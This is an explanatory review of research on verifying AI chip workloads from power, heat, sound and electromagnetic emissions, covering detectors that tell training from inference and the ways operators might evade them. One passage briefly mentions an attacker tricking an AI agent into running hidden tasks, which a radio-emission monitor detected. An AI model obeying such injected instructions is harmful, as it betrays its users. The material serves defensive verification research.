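# Power, Thermal, Acoustic and Electromagnetic Sensors for Verifying the Use of AI Chips

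## What are physical sensor channels, and what would they verify?

A working computer chip draws current, gives off heat, makes faint sounds and emits electromagnetic fields, and all four change with what the chip is computing. Engineers call each of these a physical side channel because it leaks information about the computation. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that inspectors use these channels to verify limits on computing. A company or state that had agreed to limits would declare what its chips are doing, and inspectors would check whether readings from sensors near the chips match the declaration. Nearly all the experiments so far have measured electric power or current. Using heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions for verification has still only been proposed.

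The owner of a data centre with several thousand AI chips might promise to train no new models there and declare that the chips only serve an existing model, answering users' questions. An inspector would have to find out whether the chips are also training a model, perhaps at night or in the gaps between requests. The party that runs the chips is the operator (some papers say "prover"), the outside party that checks without trusting the operator is the verifier, and the operator's statement of the work its chips ran is the declaration. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) turns this case into a statistical test. It simulates two versions of a data centre with the same smaller background jobs. In one, the main job is serving a model, as declared, and in the other it is a training run. The verifier has one trace, a series of power readings over time,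 and must decide which version produced it.

### Why digital evidence leaves a gap

An inspector would normally start with digital evidence: the operator's logs, the chips' self-reported readings, signed certificates of what a chip ran, copies of network traffic, and the verifier's reruns of parts of the declared work. These primary digital channels provide far more detail than a power meter, but each relies on the operator's hardware, software, or help.

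Telemetry, the readings a chip provides about itself through software, can reveal what the chip is doing, but an operator who controls the chip may be able to falsify them. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models), provide telemetry through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVML counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. If the operator owns the chips, this result holds only if the operator cannot switch off the counters, alter their values or feed invented readings to the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that software cannot guarantee this and that extra hardware protection would be needed. Gargiulo and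 Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, explain that without such protection, an operator could report invented readings or replay a recording of authorised work while a hidden job runs. A better classifier would not help, because the data it received would look ordinary.

Signed certificates, or attestations, are in principle the most precise evidence, because the chip itself signs a record of the code and data it ran. They can be trusted only if the chip is secure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its rival AMD. Hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip, and they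 estimate that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs would cost $120 billion.

Cryptographic methods could reduce the need to trust the chip, but they have gaps too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that protocols for proving that a training run took place need the operator's cooperation, and that schemes which send test problems to the chips run them on the suspect hardware itself. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, can cover inference, but an operator can pass using little compute with a "hollow" model. Network taps help only if the traffic between chips is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Re-execution, in which the verifier repeats part of the declared work on hardware it trusts, requires the operator to hand over code and data, and a successful repeat does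 not show what else the chips did that day.

Off-chip sensors address that last question without relying on the operator's electronics. Kimpson and colleagues list a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera beside the rack. The verifier owns the instruments and reads them directly. To fake a reading, the operator must change how the work physically runs, which is harder than changing a number in a log.

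With these sensors, a verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's software, but the operator still has to let the verifier into the building to clamp a probe around a cable, and then leave the probe alone. Some of the papers describe such signals as measurable without the operator's cooperation, which is true of the reading itself, but they pass over this requirement quickly. Gargiulo and Kulp concede that the method needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, so the agreement still has to secure that access.

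### Training and inference

Whether a sensor can separate permitted from forbidden work depends on how the two differ physically, so some background on training is needed. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in a long series of steps, each with three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari. In the optimizer update, they make those changes.

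Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes, with no backward pass or optimizer update. Memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic speed does, so Gargiulo and Kulp expected it to be electrically quieter than the rest of the training step. In their recordings, the update was the feature that made training stand out most. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, has the same three phases and counts as training here. One variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), updates only a small fraction of the parameters, so its quiet period is short and easy to miss.

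Large training runs have a second feature, a regular rise and fall in power that occurs because many chips work in step. The chips compute for a while, then stop to exchange results, and power falls until they all start again. Kimpson and colleagues put the cadence of this cycle at about once a second. A meter far from any single chip could in principle detect the cycle because thousands of chips go through it together.

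Serving a model is less regular. The chips first process the user's prompt in a short burst that draws a lot of power, called prefill. They then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decode. Serving software adds and drops requests at every decode step, so the size and composition of the batch keep changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulate decode as noise with no fixed rhythm. They based this assumption on how serving software schedules requests and had no measurements from a real facility to check it against.

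A detector turns a stretch of trace into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of forbidden work that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a regulator looking for covert training would choose a low threshold, while a cloud company worried about wrongly accusing its customers would choose a high one.

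Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. A rate of 1% per five-minute observation, which Kimpson and colleagues use for their main comparison, would produce about three false alarms a day at an honestly run data centre, because there are 288 observations in a day. They also pool a day's observations into one verdict, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

False alarms multiply when each chip has its own instrument. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single GPU. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 GPUs with a probe each produced false alarms that often, the verifier would receive more than a thousand an hour and would need some way to combine them.

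Detection rates also need careful interpretation because each applies only to the disguises the researchers tested. The telemetry classifier that scored 98.2% overall fell to about 43% on the hardest previously unseen disguise.

### Where sensors fit among the other checks

Baker and colleagues, drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, give the most complete account of what a verifier would have to establish. They focus on large-scale computing, defined as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They split the task into four subgoals that, if all met, would rule out a large-scale violation.

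| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How the sensor layer would do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work really ran as described | Re-execution of random segments on trusted chips |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code obey the rules | Evaluations on trusted chips |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no large undeclared work | Analogue sensors |
| 2.B | No hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips exist | Tracking of chips from factory to destruction |

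The paper then describes six layers of verification. Each is meant to cover all four subgoals on its own, so that using several provides redundancy. One layer uses security features inside the chips, another uses external network taps, and a third uses external analogue sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Despite its name, the analogue-sensor layer uses sensors for only one of the four subgoals, as the table shows.

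That task is subgoal 2.A, and Baker and colleagues call the method compute accounting. The verifier estimates from physical measurements how much work the chips did and checks whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Undeclared work could make the declared jobs seem needlessly slow, because something else was using the chips. It could also make the chips draw more power than the declared jobs require, or make the detailed pattern of the trace differ from what those jobs should produce. This method depends on subgoal 1.A, because if the operator has invented part of the declaration, the verifier will subtract work that never happened and leave room for a hidden job of the same size.

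Most of the 2026 experiments address a coarser question, whether a chip is training or serving. Baker and colleagues class this kind of test as a supplement that cannot complete any subgoal by itself, because many conceivable rules allow some training and forbid other training. That is true of agreements that permit only approved models, or only runs below a certain size, since inspectors must then know which model is running or how large the run is. But for the data centre that promised to train nothing, a detector that reliably told training from serving would give the inspector most of what they need. The value of a sensor therefore depends heavily on what the agreement forbids, and is greatest for a simple ban.

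Sensors cannot help with subgoal 1.B. A power trace may show that a chip is generating text, but not whether the model would help someone make a weapon or whether the operator tested it before release. The verifier must run the model to learn that.

A sensor inside a declared data centre cannot find an undeclared one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows two terms from arms control to distinguish the tasks involved. "Completeness" means accounting for all the chips, and "correctness" means checking that the known ones are doing what their owners declared. Sensors at the chip or the building help verify correctness. Completeness may well be harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity fails before the monitoring of known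 sites does. Satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Power measurements on the public electricity grid could also help find hidden sites. Parshall estimates that a hidden site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as some 20 American households, and that a site with its own meter would be easy to spot from its high, flat demand. The utility BC Hydro did something similar in British Columbia, where it compared readings from different points on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that those sites were of a similar size. Parshall also finds that grid data cannot directly detect a small cluster behind the meter of a much larger factory, and can only narrow the list of buildings to inspect.

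These divisions matter because an operator who means to cheat will look for the subgoal that is least well verified. Even excellent sensors in every declared data centre would achieve little if the operator ran other chips in an undeclared warehouse. But the sensors would force the operator to obtain those extra chips and a place to hide them.

### Origins of the idea and its standing in agreements

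Security researchers used physical signals, mostly for attacks, long before anyone applied them to AI agreements. In 2022, for example, Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A smaller body of work used such signals for defence. Clark and colleagues detected malicious software from a device's power draw in 2013, and in 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security. Supercomputer operators later learned to recognise jobs by their power signatures, but Kimpson points out that the supercomputer studies assumed nobody was trying to hide anything.

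Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed verifying AI agreements by having chips save occasional snapshots of a model's parameters, developers keep a transcript of each training run for the verifier to test, and governments track the supply of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered inferring a chip's activity from external measurements such as power consumption. They thought this would probably be difficult against a state determined to cheat, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could record correctly labelled examples. In 2025, Baker and colleagues made analogue sensors a separate layer of their verification scheme, but warned that both the sensors and the methods for interpreting them needed development.

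In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. By late November, several studies had done so, though on single GPUs or in simulation.

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force is known to require physical sensors on AI chips. Ansari reviewed the European Union's AI Act, the US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that all of them relied on computing figures reported by the companies themselves, with no independent technical check. Later agreements do not appear to have changed this. The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached in September 2026 provides for independent audits, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*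 (2026) describes it as voluntary, so it does not require any company to allow a meter. In November Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Draft agreements and research proposals are more ambitious. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include verification by devices outside the chip. One of the four is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more powerful AI. Diplomatic interest may also be growing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries might check each other's commitments, drawing on their past cooperation.

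*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Working verification tools would let the operators switch them back on.

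## What do power, heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions reveal about a chip?

All four signals start with the current that flows into a chip as its transistors switch. The wires and transistors hold small electric charges, and turning a 0 into a 1 means drawing a little charge from the power supply. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on covert compute, start from the standard formula for a chip's power:

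P = αCV²f + P_static

C is the capacitance of the chip's logic (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. The last term is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. A program changes α as it runs, and the chip's power management adjusts V and f in response. The energy each operation uses also varies, so a power reading does not convert directly into a count of operations.

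Nearly all of this power turns into heat. The heat makes the fans speed up, and the changing current creates magnetic and radio-frequency fields around the chip and its cables. The four channels are therefore not independent. Heat and fan noise mostly repeat what a power meter shows, later and less sharply. They could still help catch tampering, because an operator who interfered with the power meter would also have to falsify the heat and noise readings.

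### Power and current

A GPU's power draw changes far faster than most meters can follow. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of an AMD MI300X GPU running Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Prefill lasted about a second and decode about two more, and their power patterns were visibly different. Power also jumped repeatedly above the chip's rated limit. An industry specification lets a 700-watt accelerator draw twice its rating for up to 20 microseconds, and a meter that averages over a tenth of a second would register such a spike as an extra 0.14 watts. Jain and colleagues were studying power management on supercomputers, not verification, but they found average power too crude to characterise a program, so they grouped programs by how often and how far their power spiked.

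To follow changes this fast on a single chip, Gargiulo and Kulp and later Kimpson used a Rogowski coil. This is a long, thin spring of wire that bends into a loop around a cable. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field that circles it, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

v = M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. An integrator circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. An inspector can fit the coil without cutting the cable, and because the coil has no iron core, large currents do not saturate it.

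When the current is steady, dI/dt is zero and so is the probe's voltage, so a GPU drawing a constant 600 watts would look the same as one drawing a constant 100 watts. The probe in both experiments responds to frequencies between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so it also misses slow changes, including the rhythm of a large training run, which repeats about once a second. That rhythm can still show up indirectly, because the fast ripple in the current is stronger in some phases of a training step than in others. Kimpson's method computes the ripple's strength every two milliseconds. The set-up also has no voltage sensor, so it measures current, not power.

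The useful signal is fairly low in frequency. Gargiulo and Kulp first sampled at 100 MHz, found little above 1 MHz and settled on 10 MHz. Most of the signal that distinguished AI work was below about 20 kHz, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256. At two bytes a sample, that cuts the data from about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day to under 7 gigabytes, which matters if an inspector has to monitor thousands of GPUs.

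A drawback of slower sampling is aliasing, in which any signal above half the sampling rate appears in the recording as a false signal at a lower frequency unless a filter removes it first. Kimpson sampled about 200,000 times a second without such a filter. During training, the false signals added at most 0.32% to the variance of the trace, and training was still easy to see. When the GPU was idle, they could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal. This is more worrying, because a verifier who later changed the sampling rate might find that a GPU that really was idle no longer matched the reference.

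A coil around the supply cable also misses any power the chip draws through its slot. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source measuring tool, a modern plug-in accelerator can draw up to 75 watts through its slot and up to 600 watts through its cables. The tool measures voltage and current on both routes, resolving current changes up to 300 kHz and voltage changes up to 100 kHz, so it can report actual watts, even when the draw is steady. But its modules sit inside the server, in the path of the current, and an operator may object more strongly to that than to a clip-on coil.

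A verifier could measure power further from the chip, using the meter on a rack's power distribution unit (in effect a heavy-duty power strip) or the one on the building's supply. Kimpson and colleagues expect a practical meter at either point to take about ten readings a second. The power supplies, converters and batteries between the chip and the meter smooth out fast changes in power. The meter blurs the signal further because each reading is an average over a short period. A meter that averaged over exactly one second would show a perfectly regular one-second cycle as a flat line, so Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs readings averaged over half a second or less.

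These meters also measure the combined power draw of many chips. When chips work independently, their fluctuations partly cancel, so the fluctuation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, whereas it grows in proportion to the number when they work in step. For 10,000 chips, the total fluctuates 100 times as much as one chip if they work independently and 10,000 times as much if they work in step. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the shared rhythm of a large training run is therefore still detectable at the building meter, although almost all information about individual chips is lost.

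A sensor might not need to be on a machine's own power cable to track its power use, because equipment that draws more current slightly changes the voltage on the lines it shares with its neighbours. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, studied how a malicious customer could use this effect to time an attack on the power supply. They used voltage ripple on shared lines to follow other customers' power use in a prototype data centre, with a correlation above 0.90. Nobody is known to have tried the method on AI accelerators or for verification.

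### Heat

A verifier could measure heat with a thermal camera or with temperature sensors in the air entering and leaving the equipment. Either would respond slowly, because metal takes time to warm up. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), an NVIDIA L40S data-centre GPU under a sustained memory-heavy load took 300 seconds to climb from 39 to 65 °C, according to the chip's own telemetry. An external sensor would respond later still, because the heat has to pass through the heat sink first.

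A heat sink can warm and cool too slowly for its temperature to show much of the rhythm of training. An object's thermal time constant is the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. When a power cycle is much shorter than the time constant, the temperature swing shrinks by a factor of about 2π times the time constant, divided by the length of the cycle. If a heat sink has a time constant of 100 seconds and the training cycle repeats every second, the factor is about 630. A power swing that would change the temperature by 26 degrees if sustained would then produce a ripple of about 0.04 degrees, which is near the limit of a good thermal camera and far smaller than the disturbance from ordinary air currents.

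Slow changes are easier to measure. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) estimated the power use of neighbouring racks from the temperature of the air entering a customer's own servers. Hot air from one rack can drift several metres and enter another. The researchers modelled this flow and used a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy readings, to infer power from temperature. In experiments based on recorded power traces, they detected 54% of the periods of high combined demand, and 53% of their alarms were correct.

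Their method depends on an accurate model of the room, which becomes outdated when racks move. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) adds that heat from neighbouring servers takes around 100 seconds to arrive, and that data centres increasingly use barriers to separate hot and cold air, which weakens or removes the signal.

An inspector with access to the racks would be better placed than an eavesdropping customer. With sensors at the intake and exhaust, the inspector could calculate the heat leaving a rack from the airflow, the air's heat capacity and the rise in temperature. Barriers between hot and cold air would help keep other racks' heat out of the measurement. The same calculation works for liquid coolant. But some data centres cool with outside air, so their temperatures follow the local weather. The operator also controls the fans and the cooling plant, so the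 inspector would have to measure the airflow independently.

No published experiment has tested external heat sensors for verifying AI work. Their most plausible use is to check total power over minutes or hours. An operator who ran extra chips from an unmetered generator, for example, would still have to remove the chips' heat.

### Sound

In an air-cooled server, most of the sound comes from the fans. Each blade makes a small pressure pulse as it passes a fixed point, so the main tone's frequency is the fan's revolutions per second times its number of blades. A seven-blade fan turning 60 times a second hums at 420 Hz. Fans speed up when a server runs hot, so pitch and loudness rise with power.

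Islam and colleagues measured fan noise from four Dell servers in a quiet laboratory, using a studio microphone while they varied the load on the servers' central processors (CPUs). The energy of the sound rose with roughly the 6.8th power of the electricity used, so a 10% increase in electricity use almost doubled it. When the servers' power jumped from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about a minute to catch up, because their controller reacts to temperature. They then overshot, producing a burst of noise with no matching burst of power. Servers from a second manufacturer did not overshoot, so the pattern depends partly on fan-control software, which belongs to the operator.

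The result was much weaker in a working data centre. Islam and colleagues placed a microphone in front of a rack of 20 servers in their university's machine room and found almost the same sound energy at 2.8 kilowatts as at 4, because the air conditioner drowned out the fans. After they filtered out sound below 200 Hz, the louder setting had about 1.7 times the sound energy of the quieter one, whereas the relation from the quiet laboratory predicts about 11 times. Even so, after separating the noise of several groups of racks, they detected 54% of the periods of high demand, and 48% of their alarms were correct, which is about as good as the earlier work with heat.

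These were ordinary servers running CPU work, and the purpose was again to time attacks. The method has a further weakness for AI servers, because many of the newest ones use liquid cooling. Pumps might change speed with the load, but no one appears to have tested whether their sound reveals anything about the chips.

Electrical components such as capacitors and transformers also make sound, because they flex slightly as the current through them changes. This sound is much fainter than the fans but follows the current almost at once, so in principle it could reveal the rhythm of training, which fan noise cannot. *Acoustic cryptanalysis*, an early account of eavesdropping on computers through the sound of their components, warns that a strong enough source of broad-spectrum noise can mask the signal. The fans in a data hall are such a source. Placing a microphone beside the rack is still only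 a proposal, and on present evidence it is the weakest of the four methods.

### Electromagnetic emissions

Changing currents in a chip's power cables create low-frequency magnetic fields. Clocks, memory and other fast circuits radiate at millions or billions of cycles a second, at their switching frequencies and at whole-number multiples of them, called harmonics. Metal shielding weakens this high-frequency radiation much more than the low-frequency magnetic fields.

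The magnetic field around a long straight wire has strength B = μ₀I / 2πr, where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a physical constant. A GPU's supply may carry 30 amperes, which produces a field of about 120 microteslas at five centimetres, roughly twice the Earth's field. The field weakens with distance, so a sensor has to be close.

The best test of an external magnetic sensor on GPUs comes from malware detection. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to detect cryptojacking, in which an intruder secretly uses someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. They attached a magnetic sensor costing about three dollars to the outside of a computer's case, sampled it 38,400 times a second and processed the readings on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The monitor had no connection to the computer being monitored, so an intruder with full control of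 that computer could not switch the monitor off.

Mining suits this kind of detection because it repeats one short routine of arithmetic and memory reads. A GPU can hold only a limited number of these calculations at once, so it processes them in batches. Xiao and colleagues observed a magnetic pulse with each batch. The pulse rate is the number of calculations per second divided by the number per batch. NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti, for example, does 33 million calculations a second in batches of 22,400, so its predicted rate is 1,473 pulses a second. Across 14 GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD, such predictions differed from the measured rates by 4.5% on average.

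The intruder's mining program is not known in advance, so the monitor calculates a range of likely frequencies from the GPU's specifications and searches that range for a peak. It detected 98.6% of mining on average, with a false-alarm rate below 0.7% on every GPU model. When Xiao and colleagues set it to search the same wide band for every GPU, detection fell to 90% and the average false-alarm rate rose from 0.31% to 2.42%. The monitor also detected more than 98% of mining by previously unseen programs, and over 91% of mining when placed 24 centimetres outside a metal case. In *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, Cao, Xu and colleagues later analysed the same magnetic signal with machine learning that needs no labelled examples.

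MagTracer shows that a cheap sensor outside the case can identify one kind of GPU work. Verifying AI work would be harder. The sensor learned to distinguish mining from harmless programs that included 13 deep-learning training tasks, but it was not tested on distinguishing training from inference. A training run has no pulse rate that a verifier could calculate from the chip's specifications. The GPUs were consumer models in a desktop computer, whereas servers in a rack are stacked easily close enough for their fields to mix. Because the monitor judges each second separately, even its average false-alarm rate would mean about eleven false alarms per GPU per hour. Finally, the owner of a hijacked computer wants the sensor to work, but a cheating operator does not.

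The closest thing to a verification test using high-frequency fields was done on a laptop. In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed two software-defined radios, receivers that a computer can tune to a wide range of frequencies, about two centimetres from the laptop, which was running an AI agent. An agent carries out tasks by calling on tools such as databases and file systems, and an attacker can trick it into running something else. The radios picked up emissions from the CPU and memory, and software checked them for signs of an attack. Of the 11,800 recordings, 1,650 were of attacks. The system caught every attack, with a false-alarm rate of 1.16%.

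Other results in the same paper cast doubt on that figure. When Gan and colleagues asked the system to identify which of 16 ordinary tasks was running, it scored 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the macro-averaged F1 score), not far above guessing. Changes in temperature and differences between recording sessions could outweigh the differences between tasks. The perfect detection result came from their two original frequencies, but they discovered that one of these, 1.8 GHz, had partly recorded the computer's governor, the software that raises and lowers the clock speed, and not the work itself. Anyone who controls the machine can change the governor's settings, so a verifier using those frequencies would have unknowingly trusted the operator. After surveying the spectrum, they chose 80 MHz for the CPU and 800 MHz for the memory, and detected 90.3% of a smaller set of attacks.

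A CPU sensor could reveal activity that a GPU's current does not show. In an AI server, the CPUs load data, launch work on the GPUs and save copies of the model during training. A verifier might compare that activity with the declaration. No one has published a test of this on a data-centre server, with either radio or current sensors. Radio sensors would also pick up much more interference in a hall full of identical machines radiating at the same frequencies than they would at a desk.

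Laboratory equipment can capture far more detail at very short range. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks on neural networks, placed an electromagnetic probe near a small NVIDIA Jetson GPU and sampled the signal 20 billion times a second, or about 22 times per clock cycle. At one byte a sample, this produces 20 gigabytes every second, so the method suits short recordings of an attacker's target better than continuous monitoring. It can also expose secrets about the model that an inspector doesn't need to know.

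### From the chip to the building

A sensor's location matters as much as the signal it measures. The table lists the most relevant evidence for each combination of location and signal, assuming a site with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server and four servers to a rack.

| Attachment point | Power or current | Heat | Sound | Electromagnetic | Instruments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Tested for verification on single H200s | Chip's own telemetry only | No known test | Mining detection on 14 consumer models; attacks on small GPUs | 10,000 |
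| Host CPU | No known test for verification | No known test | Early eavesdropping research | Detection of hijacked agents on a laptop | At least 1,250 |
| Server | No known test for verification | Air temperature in attack research | Fan noise in attack research, CPU work only | No known test | 1,250 |
| Rack | Simulated for verification; voltage ripple in attack research | Neighbouring racks' heat in attack research | Fan noise in attack research, CPU work only | No known test | About 310 |
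| Building | Simulated for verification | No known test | No known test | No known test | One or a few |

A sensor on each GPU gives the most detail but requires the most intrusive access, because someone has to open every server to install it. The clip-on coil also has to go around a power cable. The H200 NVL that both research teams used is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but NVIDIA's larger servers mount eight GPUs on a shared board with no separate cable for each. On those servers, a verifier would have to measure all eight GPUs together or build sensors into the board.

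Using one meter per server would require an eighth as many meters as using one per GPU, but each would measure the GPUs' power together with that of everything else in the server. Parshall cites a measured peak of 8.48 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s during training. The chips' combined rating is 5.6 kilowatts, so even at full power they would account for only about two-thirds of the total. The rest goes to CPUs, memory, fans and power conversion losses, all of which can vary even when the GPUs' power doesn't.

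A rack or building meter needs no contact with the computers, and a single clamp in an electrical room can measure the combined power of thousands of chips. But the farther the meter is from the chips, the smaller their share of the power it measures. Parshall estimates that an H100 and its portion of the server draw about one kilowatt and that cooling adds between 30% and 110%. If cooling adds 60%, near the middle of that range, less than half of the power recorded by the building's meter goes into the chips themselves. A hidden job on a few GPUs would be indistinguishable from normal variation in the building's load, whereas a probe on one of those GPUs might reveal it within seconds.

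Electricity companies already have instruments outside the building that measure power use. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States record use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow to show how a chip is working but enough to show a large, constant load. Monitors on the feeder lines that supply a neighbourhood have a rated accuracy of around 6 to 18 kilowatts, but may detect much smaller changes. Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology agreed to within 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rating.

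Other customers then become the main source of noise. At a meter carrying about one megawatt, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, larger than the 26-kilowatt jump when a hidden cluster of 16 H100s switches on. At night, the cluster's jump would be seven to eight times the typical noise. If the company also meters the branches below that point and subtracts their loads from the total, the jump is five to seven times the noise even during the day.

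## Can a sensor on one GPU tell training from inference?

A sensor on one GPU can tell training from inference if nobody has disguised the work. In two studies published in 2026, detectors distinguished training from other work with 97 to 98% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari, in June, used the chip's own telemetry, which provides many kinds of reading about once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp, in September, used a clip-on probe outside the chip, which measures only the supply current, about ten million times a second. Both teams then tested their detectors on training disguised as other work. Most disguises failed once the detectors had learned from examples of other disguises. In both studies, the hardest disguise to detect mixed a little LoRA training into a much larger amount of genuine inference.

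### Slow telemetry from nine types of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,396 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering. They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows, which gave 26,496 examples.

A window contains only about 30 readings of each counter, so the researchers calculated 166 features per window to extract as much information as they could. Most are simple statistics for one of the nine counters, such as the average, spread or highest value. Some measure repetition by comparing a series of readings with a delayed copy of itself, which matches well if the delay equals the length of a repeating cycle. Others track how quickly memory fills up at the start of a job. Memory is a useful clue because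 training has to store much more than the model. In *FORGE*, which presents a method for saving memory, Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of 62 gigabytes when training the small language model Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way. The model's parameters take up only about 16 gigabytes.

A simpler test would use one property of the work, such as its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte fetched from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on an H100 with 286 non-training configurations, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for example, can have as high an arithmetic intensity as training. A detector therefore needs to track how the readings change over time.

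Both teams used a two-stage random forest classifier. A decision tree classifies a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. A random forest combines hundreds of these trees, each built from a different random selection of the examples, and classifies the recording by their vote. In the two-stage version, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and a second classifies the AI work as training or inference.

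Splitting the decision lets each forest use different features. Rahman and Tajdari let the forest that recognises AI work use absolute levels, such as peak memory use, but withheld them from the forest that recognises training, which relies on the shape and rhythm of the readings. An operator therefore can't defeat it just by running a powerful chip at the power level of a smaller one. How the features are combined also matters. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data, against 98.2% for the random forest.

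The 98.2% comes from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. Window length made little difference. Even five-second windows, with about five readings per counter, gave 98.15%.

The detector also worked on GPU models it was not trained on. Rahman and Tajdari held out each of the nine models in turn, trained the detector on the other eight, and tested it on the one held out. It scored above 99% on all nine models and 100% on eight of them. A detector trained on only one model worked less well on others, especially when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A verifier could develop a detector on a variety of its own GPUs and use it at sites with other NVIDIA models.

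### A fast probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp made all their recordings on one H200 NVL hosted by Amodo Design, whose Side Channel Cloud gives security researchers access to GPUs with sensors already attached. Kimpson's later recordings come from the same host. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, a mentor's page from a research training programme, describes a similar bench that also has an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers there can read the sensors from the same notebook that starts the work on the GPU, so they can match each reading to the code that was running. Benches like this make experiments much easier to start, but they also mean that almost all the published evidence from current probes comes from one type of GPU hosted by one company.

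The ordinary recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model during inference and during three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the software adds up the results of several small batches before each update. They made ten recordings of each combination, 680 in all, and reloaded the model every time so that leftovers from an earlier run could not reveal the workload. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU, for a total of 930. Each recording lasted five seconds and contained nearly 49 million samples.

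Each recording was reduced to 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. The other eight describe the envelope, which is the signal's strength in successive two-millisecond slices. These eight include, for example, how regularly the envelope repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None of the 30 features depends on the overall size of the current.

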